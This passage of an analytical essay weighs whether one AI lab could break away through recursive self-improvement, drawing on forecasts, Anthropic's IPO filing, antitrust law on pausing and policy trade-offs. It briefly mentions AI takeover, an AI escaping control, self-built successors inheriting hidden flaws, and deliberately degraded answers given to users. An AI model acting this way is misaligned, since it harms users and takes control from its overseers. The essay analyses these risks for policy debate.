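In an earlier grading of its own predictions, the team found that the measures it could quantify had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. These included benchmark scores and data-centre construction. But on the measure closest to recursive self-improvement, how much AI was speeding up research, the team put actual progress at only 17% of what it had predicted. The leading labs' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later rose above it.

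By November the team thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large swing could mean that AI's contribution rose very quickly in 2026. It could also mean that one of the two estimates was poor, since the grading and METR's assessment used different evidence.

Outsiders have judged the record differently. Recht calls it decidedly mixed, and says many of the scenario's precise predictions had already happened when the team wrote them down. One clear miss he notes is the prediction that the stock market would rise 30% in 2026, led by Nvidia. Williams thinks a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Neither scores every prediction, and it would be better if somebody outside the team did, using rules fixed in advance.

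#### What the November update leaves open

The team's forecasts pass the tests for numbers, dates and revisions more clearly than almost any others in this debate, but that doesn't make the November dates reliable. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them extend recent trends and two depend partly on figures that Anthropic or its staff reported about their own work.

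The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the old model and keeping only the cases in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. This treats the 1.7 as known, though METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the team starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7. Suppose too that an assessment like METR's would report such a figure 60% of the time if it was true, and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After reading the report, the team should put the chance at 20%:

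(0.04 × 0.6) ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.2.

The team has good reason to trust its old model less than this, and doing so would raise the figure. But the model's date of February 2027 would then deserve less trust too.

It may also be hard to tell whether the forecast has failed. Outsiders can't easily see whether a company "would rather" do without its human researchers. And if no such AI appears in 2027, the team could blame a deliberate slowdown. A slowdown is a fair exception, but somebody should settle now how long a pause has to last, and at how many labs, to count.

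The update also doesn't support a breakout. Its evidence is about automation and speed, so a person can accept every date in it and still expect the leader to have competitors. Lifland and colleagues even give a reason to doubt that a lead would last. They think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

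### Christiano's six months

Other statements from November 2026 are harder to score. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. According to Mowshowitz, he also said AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months.

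Christiano gave a date, but "a reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%. If he means 10%, he thinks there is a 90% chance that no such disaster will happen, so an uneventful May 2027 would be almost no evidence about whether he was right. He also expects very rapid progress in AI before then, which would allow an earlier test of his view if he specified how rapid it has to be. Even a small chance of such a disaster may be a good reason to act, but the size of the disaster is not evidence that it is likely.

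Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrow by May an outlier and reports that most people who worry about such extreme risks think they are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. It also quotes Kokotajlo, who is "scared, sad, and angry", and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who says some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. These are not three independent warnings, because the same METR report is the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm, and the community is small (Cotra and Christiano are married). Cotra says the debate most urgently needs far more concrete evidence, and of better quality.

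Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also asks why they needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. If they had expected METR to confirm it, the report should have changed their views only a little. A big revision can show that a forecaster responds to evidence, but it can also show that they gave earlier evidence too little weight.

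None of these statements is about which company will win. If AI systems took over, OpenAI's shareholders would lose along with everybody else.

### When sceptics are wrong

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions. Williams recounts that they gave an AI system only a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

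The superforecasters had given a probability, a date and an event that anyone could check, so theirs was a genuine forecast, and it failed. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Their forecast of 2.3% for an event that happened scores 0.977², or about 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

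A single miss doesn't show that the group is generally too cautious. If its 2.3% forecasts are accurate, about one in 43 of those events should still happen, so it takes many questions to tell bad luck from bad judgement. The miss also concerns mathematics, where software or a panel of judges can check an answer, so it bears on how soon AI might automate research but hardly at all on whether one lab could keep its lead. Believers can't conclude from the sceptics' error about the Olympiad that the sceptics are also wrong about a single winner.

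In a November 2025 paper, El Louadi made a different kind of sceptical mistake. He counted the years before AI could do any AI research as evidence against Good, who was writing about what happens once machines are good at designing machines. El Louadi argued that because nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement in the sixty years since Good wrote, people should be more sceptical that catastrophe is near.

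El Louadi also claimed that progress showed diminishing returns. Yearly spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%. A model that goes from 70% to 86% eliminates about half of its mistakes, and one that goes from 90% to 93.6% eliminates about a third, so most of the apparent slowdown in this example comes from the ceiling. He also saw no acceleration in the data, but METR later dated Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, the month before his paper.

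He was right on a more important point, that no lab had shown sustained self-improvement without people. That is still true so far, and METR found that AI at Anthropic mainly helps human researchers. He also wrote that no frontier model had ever proposed, validated or put into use a new kind of model design that its makers hadn't supplied. That claim makes a good test, because convincing evidence of such a design from a lab would count against him. But for recursive self-improvement as a whole, he gave the date as "unknown" and named no result that would change his mind, which makes his position no easier to test than Anthropic's undefined "too far ahead".

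Sceptics and believers can both say in advance what evidence would change their estimates. A sceptic who gives a breakout by one lab a 5% chance by the end of 2030 could say now that they would raise this to 30% if outside testers found that the lab's internal models were a year ahead of every rival's and that the gap had grown in three tests running. A believer who starts at 60% could name the same tests and say how far they would lower their estimate if the gap stayed at four months.

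## Deciding which market outcomes are acceptable

Regulators, investors and voters have to decide which AI industry structures they are willing to leave in place before anyone has several years of such test results. Two people may disagree about what is acceptable because they expect different things to happen, or because one of them would never trust a company with that much power. Asking what each would want if they knew for certain that no lab could break away shows which reason applies. If someone's answer changes, it depended on their forecast of whether a lab could do so.

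### Who would accept what

Few people say they want one dominant lab, but some would accept one if the right lab won. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-minded project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This makes sense if being first matters a great deal. If no breakout is possible, keeping the promise would leave customers with one fewer lab to choose from and little in return. Someone who doesn't expect a breakout might still accept a single lab, with a regulator to set its prices, if they think AI is a natural monopoly.

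Investors can be happy with a few rivals. In *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Moran (2026) quotes Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors, who expects Anthropic to get "a large slice of the opportunity", which leaves some for other companies. People who expect one lab to break away from the rest may like a shared market just as much, but they think it won't last unless somebody protects it.

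Customers have the most to gain from cheap open-weight competitors. The research firm Morningstar calculates that the price of AI output of a given quality fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. At Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests on to many models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the money. Its customers there must therefore have paid, on average, at least about twice as much as users of open models for the same amount of text, so cheap competition hasn't yet driven out expensive models. Someone who expects a breakout can welcome the low prices and still think that models a few months behind won't affect who wins.

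Public control appeals to people who think no private company should own something so powerful, and joint control by several countries appeals to people who fear a race between states. Bostrom predicted that one project would win, with extensive collaboration as the main exception. A breakout would make the case for public control more urgent, but the state would then hold the same power that people didn't want a company to have. Without a breakout, the case for public control is the usual case for a public utility, and taxpayers would have to provide the hundreds of billions of dollars that labs now raise from investors.

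A coordinated slowdown has support inside the labs. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang) reports that Sam Altman has said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, and that he called even a 10% risk of human extinction by 2030 "unacceptable". The case for a slowdown depends on expecting dangerous progress, but not on expecting a breakout. If three labs stay level, each may be afraid to stop first, so someone who expects a close race might want a slowdown even more than someone who expects a single winner.

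### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies can face lawsuits if they mislead investors in a prospectus, so a prospectus is a better guide than a pitch deck to the claims a lab is willing to defend. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November.

After a detailed reading of the filing, the blogger thezvi concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic expects one lab to win everything, since it also warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", as TechCentral.ie quotes it. Both warnings can be true if every leading lab automates its research, because none would then gain much on the others.

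Anthropic also limits what it means by closing the loop. In an amended filing, it says it doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It therefore plans to pursue RSI, but not yet full RSI. In the same amendment, the company says it may soon reach its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, which Ajeya Cotra thought it had already crossed, and that it hasn't always recognised such accelerations promptly.

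One risk listed in Anthropic's IPO filing is that an AI that helps build its successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, points out that companies commonly list many risks before they go public. They do so partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of what managers expect.

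#### Spending commitments

A company's spending commitments are stronger evidence. Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ widely, probably because they count different contracts. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian article based on Reuters, gives at least $518 billion over ten years. Anthropic either can't cancel about 80% of this, or must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. That share is about $414 billion, close to TechCentral.ie's minimum of $417 billion, a figure that could nearly double with cancellable and planned contracts. thezvi estimates about $800 billion, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives nearly $900 billion.

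The minimum equals almost 13 years of sales at the rate of the first half of 2026, but about six years at the rate of the third quarter, when revenue reached $16.8 billion. Anthropic is counting on growth. It doesn't need to defeat every rival to pay these bills, but it could be in serious trouble if its sales stopped growing or prices fell faster than usage rose.

Much of the money Anthropic spends on computing will go to competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. It will pay another $111 billion to Google, which makes Gemini. If Anthropic seemed about to pull permanently ahead of both companies, they would have little reason to offer it more chips. Its existing contracts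 would protect it for a while, since the SpaceXAI terms run into 2029, but renting computers from rivals would still make it harder to break away from them.

#### Does the share price assume a breakout?

After Reuters described a draft of Anthropic's IPO prospectus in September, the technology blogger John Gruber (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that the offering makes sense only if Anthropic is about to win a race to a "godlike super intelligence". He compared this to some religious groups' belief in the rapture.

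Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50, valuing it at about $2 trillion, and closed the first day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The closing price implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. If investors are willing to pay 25 times a company's yearly profit, Anthropic would have to earn $70 billion a year to justify that value. At a 20% profit margin, it would need $350 billion in yearly revenue, about five times its third-quarter rate.

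Anthropic's sales grew by 45% in that quarter. At that pace they would reach $350 billion in a little over a year, and at 10% a quarter in a little over four years. That would be extraordinary, but $350 billion is less than 1% of the $40 trillion of yearly knowledge work worldwide that the prospectus effectively presents as the company's opportunity, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Two or three labs could each earn that much. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to be the only winner to justify its price, though it does need enormous demand for AI and decent margins, which the commodity argument gives reasons to doubt.

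Some buyers may still be paying for the chance of a breakout. If they think there is a 5% chance that Anthropic will one day be worth $20 trillion, that chance alone is worth $1 trillion to them. We can't tell from the share price how many investors think this way, because it combines their expectations about every possible outcome into one number.

Gruber also dismissed reports that Anthropic had become profitable, but the filing partly supports them. The company made a small operating profit in the second quarter, and most of its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year was an accounting adjustment for notes that investors can convert into shares. It still had most of the $141 billion it had raised.

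Whether a dominant Anthropic would be acceptable depends partly on who would control it. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't outvote them. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the directors, but thezvi reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

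#### Pacing alone or only together

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company even if other labs don't, and will slow the general pace of development only if the whole industry does. These positions are compatible if Anthropic would hold back a particular model it thought unsafe, but would not stop merely because AI was advancing too quickly. Because Amodei didn't name a test that a model has to pass, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is keeping his promise.

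To someone who expects a breakout, slowing down alone looks pointless, because a lab that stops for six months may never catch up. The evidence so far suggests that falling behind hurts a lab but that it can recover. thezvi himself describes how Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter and then regained the lead with Claude Opus 5.5.

### Who should be allowed to use the best model?

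Anthropic limits the help its strongest models give customers with frontier AI research, but its own researchers use those models for that work. In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed the reverse, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The lab with the top-ranked model would have to agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and everyone else would get access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and that no lab could gain a dangerous amount of power.

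His second conclusion is more convincing than his first. Suppose lab A's best model scores 167 on the ECI and lab B's scores 164. A has to do its research with an older model, while B uses A's best one and builds a model that scores 170, which advances the frontier by three points. Now A can use B's new model for research but B can't, and the two change places again. The rule makes it hard for either lab to get far ahead, but progress continues.

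In the earlier model of two identical labs, a lead grew only if each lab's own feedback was strong and little of each improvement reached the other lab. Howard's rule would increase what reaches the follower and weaken the leader's own feedback. Anthropic's restrictions reduce what reaches rivals and widen the gap between the labs, though probably not by much while competitors have strong models of their own.

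Howard's rule would be hard to enforce. In September 2026 one company led the ECI overall and another led in software engineering, so labs would argue about which model was best. A lab could also avoid the top rank by never releasing its strongest model, while still using it for research. A rule that covered only public models would encourage the secrecy that makes a breakout hard to detect.

The best defence of Anthropic's position is that a rival might be less careful. In its June essay on recursive self-improvement, the company warned that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let "the least cautious actors catch up". If Anthropic is right about its rivals, sharing its best model with all of them would be reckless. But each lab may believe it is the careful one, so customers and regulators need evidence other than the lab's own opinion.

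Howard also claimed that Anthropic had said it would "sabotage" people who used its models for frontier research. "Sabotage" is his word for the restrictions. Whether or not the restrictions are justified, a lab should tell customers when it is applying them. A customer who is openly refused can go elsewhere, but one who gets deliberately worse answers may publish false results or build an unsafe system without knowing why.

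Howard would rather open up recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible than have a slowdown. He made the proposal to show what a leading lab should do if it really wanted to slow down. That is a fair challenge, but a lab could reply, without contradicting itself, that it wants everyone to slow down, and that giving its best model to all its competitors would speed most of them up.

### Are several labs safer than one?

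In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff had proved wrong. He said that the leading models performed about equally well and that companies kept overtaking one another, which should not happen if the first company to improve its own AI leaves everyone behind. He thought this was close to the best possible situation, because having several strong private companies would make it harder for a government and a single company to combine their power and use AI to control people.

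Sacks's observation about the models still holds fifteen months later. But he wrote two months before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic began, when no lab's AI was doing most of its research. The lack of a breakout then is weak evidence of what would happen once a lab's AI does most of that work.

Sacks has a good argument about the abuse of power, but accidents are a different problem. Suppose each lab has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by losing control of its AI. With one lab the risk is 2%, and with five independent labs it is about 10%. Suppose also that a single lab has a 20% chance of abusing its power, and that competition among five reduces this to 2%. The total risk is then about 22% with one lab and 11% with five, so Sacks is right. But if carelessness caused by the race raises each of the five labs' risk of an accident to 5%, their total risk is about 24%, slightly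 higher than with one lab.

These numbers are invented, but they show that we can't decide which outcome is acceptable just by counting labs. The case for several labs over one careful lab gets stronger the more one worries about tyranny, and weaker the more one worries about accidents in a race. Someone who agrees with Sacks about tyranny but thinks a breakout is possible can't just leave the market alone, because it might not stay competitive.

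### Could the labs legally agree to slow down?

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if labs used the time to make AI safer. American companies that agreed to such a delay might break the law.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why an agreement between labs to pause could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification, and these usually include agreements to limit output. If competing labs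 promise one another not to develop or sell new models, a court may treat that as an agreement to limit output.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The labs could reply that an AI disaster would mostly harm people who never bought anything from them, but they can't be sure that a court would agree.

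The details of the agreement matter a great deal. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which labs test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models until somebody has fixed the problem. Felstead compares three versions:

- Each lab decides for itself whether to pause. Because there is no agreement, there is little legal risk, but a lab that stops alone may just hand the lead to another.
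- Each lab signs a contract with the same independent auditor, who runs the tests and decides when to pause. This is easier to defend, though one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work.
- The labs sign a formal agreement with each other. This is the riskiest version, since it may count as a plain restriction of output.

Firm promises, inspections and penalties would make a pause between the labs work, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that the labs had an illegal agreement. Even if the labs expected to win in court, they might spend years fighting lawsuits in which a losing company has to pay three times the damage it caused. A promise from federal officials not to prosecute wouldn't stop state attorneys general from suing.

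Congress could solve most of this antitrust problem by ordering all frontier labs to stop when their models reach specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead sees no sign that Congress will do this soon. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help sooner by explaining which safety agreements they would judge under the rule of reason. They have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors.

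Even a legal pause might not work. The best open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the leaders, so if only the three leading American labs stopped for a year, others might catch up, though they would probably slow down as they ran out of new ideas to copy. The agreement would therefore need to cover developers in China as well. It would also have to cover research. If the labs stopped only large training runs, and software efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, after a year they could get about six times as much from the same chips, and capabilities would jump when the pause ended.

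Customers would bear some of the cost of a slowdown. A 97% fall in price over about 22 months means that prices halved roughly every four months. If all of that fall came from new models, a one-year pause would leave customers paying about seven times what they would otherwise have paid. The true figure would be lower, because competitors could go on making existing models cheaper to run, but customers would still pay more, even if nothing would have gone wrong without the pause.

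The government could test every frontier model before release, instead of relying on an agreement between companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks that include automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* calls this an attempt to protect established companies, and compares Anthropic to a drug company designing an approval process that generic drug makers can't afford.

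Whether a testing requirement is fair depends on who has to take the tests and who pays. If testing costs $20 million, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of a year's revenue at the current rate, but a developer with sales of $100 million would spend 20%. A regulator could avoid this unequal burden by testing only the most capable models and paying for the tests with public money. That would exempt most open-weight developers, but not those with the most capable models, which can't be recalled after release.

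### When a small chance is enough

A regulator who isn't sure whether a breakout is possible can compare two mistakes. Let p be the chance of a breakout, L the loss it would bring, and C the cost of preventing one that would never have happened. Prevention pays if

p × L > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as p > C ÷ (L + C). If L is 50 and C is 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. Someone who gives a breakout a 5% chance should therefore support prevention, even though they think it is very unlikely to be needed.

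The rule assumes that prevention always works. If a policy would stop only one breakout in ten, its expected benefit falls to p × 5, and the threshold rises to about 17%. Also, p has to be the chance of a breakout, not the chance that AI takes over AI research.

As L grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero. If a breakout would destroy everything people will ever value, almost any chance of it seems to justify almost any sacrifice to prevent it. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people who can't tell whether God exists should live as believers, because they lose little if they are wrong and gain infinite happiness if they are right. The usual objection is that many gods are possible, and one might punish people for worshipping another, so the same wager supports several contradictory religions.

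The argument about AI labs has a similar weakness. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of a breakout, and that a trusted lab would be the winner in half of those cases. A government could choose one of three policies, whose effects are again invented:

- Breaking up the leading lab lowers the chance of a breakout to 4% and costs 1.
- Backing the trusted lab raises the chance of a breakout to 15%, but makes the trusted lab the winner in 90% of cases. It costs 0.5.
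- Slowing every lab lowers the chance of a breakout to 3% and costs 3.

The table gives the expected loss, including the cost of the policy, under three beliefs about what is dangerous. In the last column, rapid progress has a separate 10% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 50, whoever is ahead, and a slowdown cuts that chance to 2%.

| Policy | Any single winner costs 50 | The trusted lab costs 5, any other winner 50 | Any single winner costs 50, and speed is dangerous too |
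|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5.0 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| Break up the leader | **3.0** | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| Back the trusted lab | 8.0 | **1.9** | 13.0 |
| Slow every lab | 4.5 | 3.8 | **5.5** |

Everyone here agrees on how likely a breakout is and how bad the wrong winner would be, but each belief favours a different policy. Backing the trusted lab is the best choice if the trust is justified and the worst if it isn't. Anyone who argues that even a small risk of a breakout justifies their plan therefore needs to explain why it doesn't justify the opposite plan instead.

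The comparison with Pascal is only partly right. A 10% chance of a serious loss is a normal reason to buy insurance, and evidence about the gap between labs can raise or lower the estimate. The argument becomes like Pascal's wager when nobody can give a reason for the probability and the conclusion depends entirely on the size of the loss.

### Policies that help either way

Some measures would be useful whether or not a breakout is possible, though none of them is free:

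| Measure | Use if a breakout is possible | Use if it isn't | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular outside tests of unreleased models | Regulators can see a growing gap | Customers and investors can check labs' claims | Labs lose time and risk leaks |
| Limits on exclusive chip contracts, and a right for customers to move their data | Rivals can stay in the race | Customers can switch suppliers | Suppliers and labs may invest less |
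| Narrow legal permission for joint safety work | Labs can stop together in an emergency | Labs can share tests and warnings | Companies may use it to hide a cartel |
| Better protection against theft | A thief can't take over the leader's advantage | Criminals can't steal dangerous models | Useful ideas spread more slowly |

Outside tests are useful mainly because they let a regulator put off more expensive steps. Suppose the chance of a breakout is 5%, with L at 50 and C at 1 as before. The expected loss is 2.5 if the regulator does nothing and 0.95 if it adopts full prevention now. Suppose also that testing costs 0.05, detects 70% of breakouts early enough to stop them, and gives false alarms in 10% of the other cases. The expected loss is then 0.05 for the tests, 0.75 for missed breakouts and about 0.1 for false alarms, or 0.9 in total, which is slightly better than full prevention. But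 if the tests detect only half of all breakouts in time, the total is 1.4, which is worse than acting at once.

So the tests have to be frequent. Testers who visit a lab once a year would probably miss a six-month breakout, and even quarterly visits might be too late if the regulator then needs a year to go to court. Regulators should decide in advance how large a gap has to be, and for how many rounds of tests it has to grow, before they limit the leader's research or make it share its models. The leader would then also know what to expect.

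Legal permission for joint safety work can start with activities that don't restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the law can allow joint testing, shared information and pooled resources without giving up its core principles. He doesn't want a general exemption for AI labs. A regulator could require the labs to publish their agreements, keep prices out of them and renew the permission every year.

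Protection against theft is the least neutral of the four measures because theft and leaks can help rivals catch up. It is still hard to argue for leaving dangerous models unguarded, so a government that helps the leader improve its security should test more often how far ahead the leader is.

Investors can protect themselves in a similar way by owning parts of several labs and their suppliers. Google makes its own frontier models, but it also bought shares in Anthropic, as did Microsoft and Nvidia, in a private sale at the time of the listing. Suppose one of five equally promising labs will grow fortyfold in value and the other four will become worthless. Someone who puts everything into one lab has an 80% chance of losing it all, while someone who divides the money equally ends up with eight times the original amount whichever lab wins. This works only if the winner's shareholders keep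 the profits, which they might not if a government took over the lab or its AI escaped control.
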